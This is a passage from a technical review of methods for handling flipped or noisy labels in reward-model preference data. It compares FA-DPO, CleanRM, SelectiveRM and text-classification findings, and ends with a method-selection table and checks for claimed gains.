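People can differ greatly in β. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slopes of their response curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. The model has no separate flip rate, and its fitted error rate for a one-step difference is 39% at the lowest slope and 6% at the highest. Response times provided information that the labels did not. They fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target to 1.4 seconds at the largest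 difference. A developer who records how long labellers take might be able to tell close calls from careless answers, though judging angles is simpler than judging chatbot responses.

Flip rates of ε and 1 − ε are also exactly ambiguous, because switching between them and reversing all the scores leaves every predicted probability the same. A flip model is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, and the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes this kind of ambiguity, called label switching, in such mixtures. Assuming that fewer than half the labels are flipped removes this ambiguity, but the flip rate can still be confused with the scale of the scores.

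### Anchor pairs and neighbours in preference data

An anchor pair would be one where every careful labeller picks the same response, but few pairs are likely to qualify when both responses come from similar models. At a true margin of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, 13.8% of labels go to the worse response, so using that share as the estimate overstates the flip rate by nearly four percentage points. At a margin of 5, the overestimate is half a percentage point.

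Selecting the pairs with the most confident predictions, as Wu and colleagues do for images, is risky with reward models. On training pairs, a model may be confident because it has memorized the labels, including flipped ones. Using held-out pairs avoids this, but an overconfident model may still give its choices a 98% probability when only 90% of the labels agree with them. It is better to use the model only to choose the pairs, then count how many recorded labels contradict it.

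The count can still be too low if labellers share the model's biases. A model that favours long answers may be most confident when one response is much longer. If the labellers also favour long answers, their errors match the model's predictions and are not counted.

The flip rate on anchor pairs also may not apply to other pairs. Luo and colleagues note that annotators can err on easy comparisons through a careless click or a swapped pair. Annotators are more likely to misjudge quality on difficult comparisons, and anchor pairs contain few of them.

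Developers can directly estimate the rate of careless errors by pairing a good answer with an answer to an unrelated prompt and mixing these anchor pairs into the labelling queue. With 500 anchor pairs and a 5% error rate, the standard error is about one percentage point. The estimate doesn't include mistakes on harder comparisons.

In preference data, the nearest equivalent of neighbouring images is a second label for the same pair. But labellers who make no mistakes still disagree on close pairs, as the earlier agreement calculations showed, so an estimate based on disagreement between the two labels counts chance choices as flips.

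Using similar pairs instead of repeated ones introduces another problem, because similar text is weak evidence that two pairs have the same clean label. For example, two pairs of mathematical answers may differ by a single digit, and that digit may decide which answer is correct.

### An estimate from expert comparisons

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, estimated a flip rate from real human comparisons. Researchers in materials science and physics looked at plots of the electronic structure of two crystals and chose the one they preferred. The training data contained 3,504 votes on 2,953 pairs, most of them with a single vote. The estimate took four steps:

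1. Divide the comparisons into five parts and train a reward model on four of them, fitting a flip rate at the same time.
2. Discard that flip rate and freeze the reward model.
3. On the remaining part, estimate the flip rate again, together with a factor that rescales all the margins.
4. Repeat so that each part serves once as the held-out data.

The second estimate is necessary because the reward model fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly. Estimating flips from those comparisons would give too low a rate, because memorized errors look like correct labels. The scale also needs refitting, because an overconfident model would make ordinary close calls look like flips.

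The estimated flip rate was about 5%. In the same data, 21% of votes disagreed with a score that physicists use to rate the property in question. A developer who treated that score as the clean label would have estimated a flip rate about four times as high. Even with a perfect reference, the disagreement rate would overestimate the flip rate, because it would also count choices made by chance.

A simple check is to reverse another 10% of the labels at random and repeat the estimate, which should rise from 5% to 14%. This shows whether the estimator responds to flips, but not whether the original 5% were flips or misclassified close calls.

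### A flip rate for each pair

A single rate cannot show where the errors are. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a rate for each pair with a method called FA-DPO, short for flipping-aware DPO. It uses logistic regression,

ε(x) = σ(w · h(x) + w₀),

where h(x) is a list of features of the pair and the weights w and w₀ are learned. The features cover response length, the probability that the policy gives to each response, and the DPO reward. For each of these, the model uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses does not change the estimated rate.

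Training starts with ordinary DPO as a warm-up. It then alternates between updating the flip model for some number of batches with the policy fixed and updating the policy with the flip model fixed. Both updates use the corrected loss above, with ε(x) in place of a single flip rate. If the estimated rate for a pair exceeds 50%, the gradient changes direction and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label. Reliability-weighted DPO also adjusts each pair separately, but bases the weight on the pair's margin instead of a list of features.

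The experiments flipped labels according to a rule based on features of each pair. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs for Pythia-1B, a small language model. HH_Golden is a preference dataset whose preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. "Best rival" is the most accurate of the four other methods in each case.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: DPO | Best rival | FA-DPO | HH_Golden: DPO | Best rival | FA-DPO |
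|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

Larger models gave similar results. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

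FA-DPO is more accurate on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. This would be very surprising if the flips were random, because at a uniform flip rate of 40%, a label on a close pair carries only about 4% as much information as a clean one. In these experiments, however, a logistic model gave each pair a flip probability, and the label was reversed whenever that probability exceeded 0.8, so pairs with the same features were either all flipped or all left alone. A method that finds the boundary between the two groups can reverse the flipped labels and recover nearly all the information.

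FA-DPO also used the same type of model that produced the flips. The researchers made the task harder by giving the method only the length features in these runs, but human errors are still unlikely to follow such a sharp rule. The results therefore show how well the method can work when errors are highly predictable.

Higher accuracy did not always produce a much better chatbot. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was 19 points higher than DPO's, but its win rate against the starting model was only about five points higher (69.8% versus 64.4%). On HH_Golden, the gap in win rate was much larger (78.6% versus 26.9%).

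With 20% of HH_Golden labels flipped, accuracy was between 96.8% and 98.6% with the warm-up and between 77.0% and 85.0% without it, about the same as ordinary DPO. The method therefore still depends on early learning. Its convergence proof for the flip model assumes that the policy already predicts the clean preferences correctly, so the proof does not resolve the difficulty of distinguishing the flip rate from the reward scale. Letting the flip rate depend on the size of the margin makes them harder to distinguish, because a rate that grows with the margin can have the same effect as many different reward scales.

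FA-DPO's features also cannot represent a one-sided bias. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and annotators mislabel half of the other 40%. The recorded labels then favour the longer response in 80% of pairs, and the overall flip rate is 20%. The length features are the same whichever response is better, so pairs with the same lengths get the same estimated flip rate. If the model uses only length, correcting for a 20% flip rate gives (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 1, so it learns that the longer response is always better. Without the correction, it would have learned 80%, which is closer to the true 60%.

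### CleanRM: two rates and a small clean set

Using separate rates for pairs where the longer response is better and for all other pairs would solve this problem. CleanRM, by Pan and colleagues, also uses two rates, but for labels that mark single responses as good or bad. The rate μ is the probability that a good response is labeled bad, and ν is the probability that a bad response is labeled good. Both can vary between responses.

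Pan and colleagues say that such rates generally cannot be identified from noisy labels alone, so they keep 5% of the training data clean. They estimate the rates as follows:

1. A small network on top of a language model predicts μ and ν for each response with a noisy label.
2. The algorithm converts the recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the clean label, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
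3. It matches the noisy examples to the clean ones by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. A match costs more if the responses differ in content or their labels disagree.
4. It adjusts the network to lower the total cost, and repeats.

If a response has μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a good label becomes 1.29 and a bad label becomes −0.14. Neither is a valid label, but on average they equal the true label. A good response gets a good label 80% of the time, so its average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. For a bad response, the average is 0.

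The reward model then trains on a loss that combines the losses for the two possible labels so that, if the estimated flip rates are correct, the expected loss equals the loss on clean labels.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets with simulated errors whose rates varied from response to response. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the clean labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

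| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Rates per response, corrected probability | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual rates with a single global one lowered R² from 0.343 to 0.100 on HelpSteer and by less on the other datasets. The global version also forced μ and ν to be equal, so the test does not separate the effect of ignoring differences between responses from the effect of ignoring the direction of the errors. The method in the third row, which corrects the predicted probability as the formula for comparisons above does, also did worse than CleanRM's own loss. CleanRM had the highest R² in a comparison with 20 other noise-handling methods.

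CleanRM does not yet apply to pairwise comparisons, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work. An extension would have to swap the two flip rates when the order of the responses is swapped. It would also need enough clean comparisons of each kind, including ones where the shorter response is better, to estimate the two rates separately.

### What a clean sample can and cannot fix

A relabelled sample can separate flips from chance choices, provided that each pair in it gets two new labels. Let A₀ be the share of pairs on which two careful labels agree, and A₁ the average agreement between the recorded label and a careful one. A flip turns agreement into disagreement and the reverse, so if flips are equally likely on easy and hard pairs,

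A₁ = ε + (1 − 2ε)A₀, which gives ε = (A₀ − A₁) / (2A₀ − 1).

If careful labels agree with each other on 80% of pairs and with the recorded labels on 74%, the flip rate is (0.80 − 0.74) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%. With only one new label per pair, a developer would see a disagreement rate of 26% and could mistake it for the flip rate.

For 1,000 pairs with two new labels each, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%. If the clean labels were certain, one new label per pair would give a standard error of just under one point. Randomness in the choices therefore doubles the number of labels needed and still makes the estimate less precise.

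Finding where the errors occur takes much more data. Dividing the 1,000 pairs evenly among ten types of prompt leaves 100 for each, with a standard error of nearly seven points. The difference between two types has a standard error of almost ten points, so the sample could not reliably distinguish a flip rate of 5% from one of 15%. It is more useful to test one or two suspected causes, such as a preference for longer responses, and to oversample the pairs they would affect.

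A clean sample does not identify which labels outside it are wrong. It also misses mistakes that both the careful labellers and the original labellers make. If both groups favour long answers, their labels agree and the estimated flip rate is too low.

A more basic objection is that some comparisons have no clean label. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels, unlike labels in a mathematical dataset, are not ground truth, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Pan and colleagues illustrate their noise model with two appropriate responses, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They acknowledge that neither quality always matters more, but still treat a vote for empathy as a possible departure from a true preference for practical help.

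Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the practical response and 40% the empathetic one, and none of them makes a mistake. If the experts who relabel the sample follow a guideline that favours practical help, they will count the empathetic labels as flipped and estimate a flip rate of 40% for such pairs. Correcting for it gives (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 1, so the reward model learns that all annotators prefer the practical response.

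Okabe and colleagues use a test that can help detect whether annotators share a standard that the clean labels lack. If two annotators depart from the clean label independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of pairs, which is 32% when both rates are 20%. If they disagree less often than that, they may share such a standard. Ten experts judged the same 200 pairs of crystals, and with the numerical score as the clean label, 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts disagreed less often than the formula predicts. Difficult pairs can also lower disagreement relative to the formula, because everyone errs on them more often, so Okabe and colleagues accounted for difficulty before concluding that the experts shared a standard. For chatbot responses, the shared standard could be a legitimate value or a common bias, and somebody would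 have to read the pairs to find out which.

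## Comparing the methods and checking a claimed gain

Most experiments so far compare a new method with a few rivals, and each experiment uses its own data and kind of noise. Two papers instead run many classification methods on the same reward data. One is *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which proposes SelectiveRM, and the other is the CleanRM paper by Pan and colleagues. The two papers share some authors, so they are not independent. Both train on single responses marked good or bad instead of on comparisons.

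### Partial matching in SelectiveRM

SelectiveRM drops labels that conflict with the model's predictions for similar responses. In each batch, it computes a mismatch score for pairing the label of response i with the prediction for response j. The score is the squared distance between the two responses' text embeddings, plus the loss that prediction j would have under label i. Ordinary optimal transport would match every label with a prediction so that the total mismatch is as low as possible. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the labels and leaves out those that would add the most mismatch. Suppose a response labelled "bad" closely resembles several responses that the model rates as good. Matching its label with one of their predictions gives a high loss, and matching it with a low prediction for a dissimilar response adds a large distance, so the label tends to stay unmatched. The model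 then trains only on the matched labels.

With 20% of labels flipped, κ should be about 0.8. The researchers set it from the noise rate estimated by Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. That estimate is risky for preference data. Cleanlab flags 1% to 6% of the labels in the three datasets they train on, but 39% of those in HH-RLHF. They list about twice as many HH-RLHF examples as the dataset has training comparisons, which suggests that they split each comparison into a "good" and a "bad" response. A decent answer that lost to a better one then looks mislabelled, even though the comparison was correct. A developer who set κ this way on HH-RLHF would discard nearly two fifths of the data.

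### The two comparisons

The tables below give R² on clean test labels. The SelectiveRM paper reversed each training label with a probability of 20%. CDR is an early-learning method that tries to delay memorization by restricting which weights can fit the labels freely. ILDE, the best of the older methods in this test, replaces hard labels with estimated probabilities.

| Method (SelectiveRM paper) | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
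|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction (flip rate in the loss) | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| CDR | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.682 |
| Label Wave | 0.241 | 0.446 | 0.729 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Every method beat ordinary training on all three datasets, but forward correction, co-teaching and CDR did so by only 0.01 to 0.04. How noise is handled could matter more than the size of the language model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, moving from the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 raised R² from 0.648 to 0.686 with ordinary training, while SelectiveRM reached 0.735 with the smaller model.

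Label Wave is the most informative entry because it changes only the epoch at which training stops. It achieved between 67% and 77% of SelectiveRM's improvement, depending on the dataset. The ordinary runs also used early stopping, ending after 30 epochs without improvement on noisy validation data. If the settings were otherwise the same, ordinary training must have produced a much better model at an earlier or later epoch than the one it kept.

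An ablation on HelpSteer tests the two parts of SelectiveRM separately. Using the text distance but matching every label gave an R² of 0.259. Leaving some labels unmatched but ignoring the text distance gave 0.279, and the full method, which does both, gave 0.308. The 0.279 is hard to interpret because, without the text distance, the penalty for a match doesn't depend on which response a label came from, so shuffling the labels within a batch would leave the loss unchanged. That version presumably kept some other link between labels and responses.

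Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on clean labels and used its predicted probabilities to set each label's chance of being flipped, so that the flips would vary from response to response. This comparison does not include CDR or Label Wave. TrainRef, the strongest competing method, uses a small clean set to curate the noisy data.

| Method (CleanRM paper) | Clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
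|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | none | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Co-teaching | none | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | none | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 5% | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 5% | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Clean labels did not guarantee a good result. Seven of the eight competing methods that used them scored below SelectiveRM on HelpSteer, most far below. The comparison also lacks a simple control, a model trained on the clean labels alone. Five percent of the data is roughly 1,400 labels for HelpSteer and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF. All the models start from an existing reward model, so a few thousand clean labels might be enough to train a good final layer.

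### What these designs can and cannot test

Both papers convert graded scores into two classes. UltraFeedback's overall score runs from 1 to 10, but answers just above and just below the cut-off get opposite labels, both treated as certain. The SelectiveRM paper gives the cut-off as the mean in one place and the median in another, and the choice could change the labels considerably on a five-point scale like HelpSteer's.

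R² is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the labels, so the published errors on HelpSteer imply a variance of 0.09. The resulting classes are therefore uneven, with only about one test label in ten in the smaller class. If the training data have the same split, flipping 20% of the labels at random leaves 8 correct labels in the smaller class for every 100 responses and adds 18 wrong ones, so more than two thirds of the labels in that class are wrong. Comparisons can't become this uneven, because swapping the two responses swaps the label. The HelpSteer columns therefore probably overstate how much a method would help on comparisons.

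R² also penalises errors that do not affect ranking. Suppose the text fully determines the clean label, 20% of labels are flipped, and a model learns the noisy labels' probabilities exactly. It gives every good response a probability of 0.8 and every bad one 0.2. The ranking is perfect, but the squared error is 0.04, so R² is 0.84 with balanced classes and 0.56 on HelpSteer. Forward correction would remove this error if it used the right flip rate. It raised R² by at most 0.03 in the SelectiveRM comparison, so either the estimated rate was wrong or most of the error had another cause.

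The training procedure also differs greatly from the usual one. SelectiveRM trains a three-layer network on frozen embeddings from an existing reward model for up to 600 epochs. CleanRM uses a similar small network on top of the same starting model, with the same limit on epochs. Training for that long gives a network ample time to memorize labels, so early-stopping methods like Label Wave have room to help. They have less room when a reward model is trained for only one epoch.

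Neither paper tests full fine-tuning on comparisons for one epoch. Their results show that noise handling can help a small network that trains for a long time on scored responses, but not whether SelectiveRM would beat a well-tuned reward model trained in the usual way. The modest result for co-teaching also doesn't contradict the larger gains of Collaborative Reward Modeling, which fine-tuned language models on comparisons.

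### Effects on the trained policy

Both papers also used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune language models with 20 steps of reinforcement learning. They then tested the language models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and another language model judged whether each answer was safe. The table gives the share of safe answers in the CleanRM paper on three sets of such prompts.

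| Reward model | Qwen3-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN | LLaMA3.1-8B: HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| SelectiveRM | 72.7% | 43.2% | 66.1% | 64.8% | 54.4% | 53.1% |
| TrainRef | 74.9% | 44.3% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

The gains in the SelectiveRM paper were smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench, from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT and from 65.8% to 68.4% on DAN. HarmBench had 2,000 test cases, so a gap of 1.8 points could be due to chance. With LLaMA2-7B, which already gave safe answers to 95.3% of HarmBench prompts, SelectiveRM added 1.2 points there and 3.6 on FFT.

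In all twelve combinations of language model and prompt set, the policies ranked in the same order as their reward models' R² on PKU-SafeRLHF. This supports R² as a guide to policy performance, though the agreement is closer than one would expect. TrainRef and SelectiveRM differ by only 0.002 in R², yet TrainRef's policy was ahead in all six of their comparisons.

The judge counts a refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%. Neither paper reports whether the policies stayed helpful, and neither includes co-teaching, CDR or Label Wave in this part of the experiment.

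### What happened in text classification

Text classification researchers encountered the gap between random and realistic noise several years earlier. Before pretrained models became standard, noise handling could improve a text classifier's performance by as much as 30%. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested whether such methods still helped BERT. They compared co-teaching, two versions of the noise matrix and label smoothing with ordinary fine-tuning, using noisy validation data to decide when to stop each run early. They gave co-teaching the true noise level and used the true matrix in one version of the noise matrix method, so that estimation errors could not reduce their performance.

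Randomly replacing 70% of the labels with wrong ones lowered BERT's accuracy by only about 10% on news articles in four classes. The best noise-handling method raised accuracy by less than 4% at any level of random noise, and no method was consistently the best.

The realistic noise came from Hausa and Yorùbá news texts whose topics had been labelled by simple rules. One rule assigned a text to the class "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or capital. Half the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on clean labels. The best method recovered less than 1.5%. With random noise, a threshold on the loss separated wrong labels from correct ones well. With rule-based noise, the losses for wrong and correct labels overlapped much more, and noise handling did not make them easier to separate. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*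 (2022) describes the same overlap for human labelling mistakes, which depend on the text and so follow patterns a model can learn.

In *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast on a much larger dataset. It contains about 500,000 product titles from an online marketplace, in 5,692 categories, and the listings gave the wrong category for 15% of them. Ordinary fine-tuning of a text encoder reached 63.7% accuracy with the listings' labels, compared with 74.9% on clean labels and 72.0% when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Early-learning regularization also scored 63.7% with those labels, and co-teaching scored 63.3%. Early-learning regularization had been the best method on three kinds of artificial noise that depended on the category, adding 1.3 points on average.

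The models' errors on validation products, which they had not trained on, help to explain this. When a product was mislabelled, their predictions matched the wrong label up to 70% of the time. This almost never happened with the two simplest kinds of artificial noise. The models had learned the sellers' habits as a general pattern, so holding them to their early predictions could not help.

Larger language models have not changed this result for co-teaching. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same three datasets. Their own method, Delora, trains one set of LoRA matrices to fit clean labels and another to fit wrong ones, and treats a label as clean if the first set fits it better.

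| Dataset | Share of labels wrong | Ordinary fine-tuning | Co-teaching | Delora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa news | 50% | 49.8% | 46.5% | 60.1% |
| Yorùbá news | 33% | 67.0% | 66.2% | 78.6% |
| AlleNoise | 15% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 76.3% |

Delora's gains are large, but it relies on GPT-4o to choose trustworthy examples for training the detector and to relabel the examples that the detector rejects. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's labels. On a five-class dataset of film reviews, GPT-4o alone classified 70.5% of the test examples correctly, while Delora's best result was 57.6%. An equivalent method for reward models would have a stronger model relabel the suspect comparisons, and a fair baseline would train directly on the stronger model's labels.

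These results do not rule out a benefit for reward models, because most of the classification tasks have more than two classes and none involves comparing two answers. But the results are a good reason to distrust a method that its developers have tested only on random flips. Preference labels also depend on visible features, such as length, much as the rule-based labels depended on country names.

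### Choosing a method

The table suggests a first method to try in several situations. It draws on many separate experiments, since no study has tested all these methods together on preference comparisons. "Random" noise means careless errors that don't depend on the content.

| Passes over the data | Clean labels | Second model affordable | Suspected noise | First method to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
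| One | None | No | Random | Ordinary loss with a tuned learning rate; add a cautious flip rate if probabilities matter |
| One | None | Yes | Random | Score each half of the data with a model trained on the other half, and drop the clearest contradictions |
| Two or more | None | No | Random | Iterative data smoothing, or selection by average loss |
| Two or more | None | Yes | Random | Co-teaching, with a different data order for each model |
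| Any | A few hundred | Either | Unknown | Ordinary loss; use the clean labels to choose the checkpoint |
| Any | Several thousand | Either | Depends on content | Separate flip rates for different kinds of pair, compared with training on the clean labels alone |
| Any | A few hundred, from affected pairs | Either | Favours a visible feature, such as length | Relabel as many affected pairs as possible |
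| Any | None | Either | Close calls or disagreement | Keep all the labels and collect second ones where possible |

The first consideration in choosing a method should usually be the kind of noise the developer suspects. If annotators share a bias, a second model will probably learn it too, and extra passes will only reinforce it. If most of the pairs whose labels a model contradicts are close calls, dropping them removes information that the reward model needs. The developer can often tell which applies by reading 100 or 200 of the pairs whose labels a held-out model contradicts most strongly.

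The advice for several thousand clean labels is the least certain, because it rests on CleanRM's results with single responses.

### Checks for a claimed gain

None of the experiments described so far includes all of the following checks. A developer who can run only a few should start with the baseline and natural-noise checks, because those are the most likely to make a gain disappear.

1. Compare the method with a tuned one-epoch baseline. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, changing only the learning rate moved the one-epoch score by more than four points. A method with carefully chosen settings could beat an untuned baseline by as much without handling noise at all. Both sides also need several random seeds. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2-7B scored 52.2 on question answering after training with 30% of the answers wrong, but 73.9 with 40% wrong.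 More noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences between runs can be very large.

2. Give both sides equal compute and equal data. A method that trains two models should compete with one larger model, as Collaborative Reward Modeling did, and also with the average score of two ordinary models. Averaging reduces random errors without selecting any data. If the method uses clean labels or a stronger model's judgments, the baseline should train on them too.

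3. Do not tune the method on the true flip rate. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues supplied the true noise level to show the most that the methods could achieve, but a developer with real data doesn't know it. A useful test is to give the method a rate half as high as the true one, then one half as high again, and see whether the gain survives. The researchers should choose all other settings on noisy validation labels, or on a small clean set that every method may use.

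4. Test natural noise as well as random flips. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) leaves random flips out entirely, because BERT already resists them. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* builds realistic noise from the differences between successive rounds of annotation. For comparisons, a researcher could take a dataset with several judgments per pair, train on one annotator's label and test against the majority of the others. Some of the differences will be real disagreements, so this measures how well the method recovers the majority view. There should also be a run with no added flips, to show how much of the gain has other causes.

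5. Report accuracy on close pairs separately. Suppose half the test pairs are clear and half are close. A method that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on the clear pairs and lowers it from 60% to 57% on the close ones improves the average by one point, but it has become worse at the harder judgments. Close pairs need several careful labels each, because a single label is often a chance choice.

6. Measure the quality of the policy. Reward models that differ on a benchmark can produce nearly identical chatbots, as Malik and colleagues found when they compared one epoch with three. The test should cover helpfulness as well as safety, and the judge should not be the model that supplied the training labels. It should also include the policy before reinforcement learning and, where possible, a policy trained with a reward model that learned from clean labels. Those two results show how much there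 was to gain, and how much of it the method recovered.
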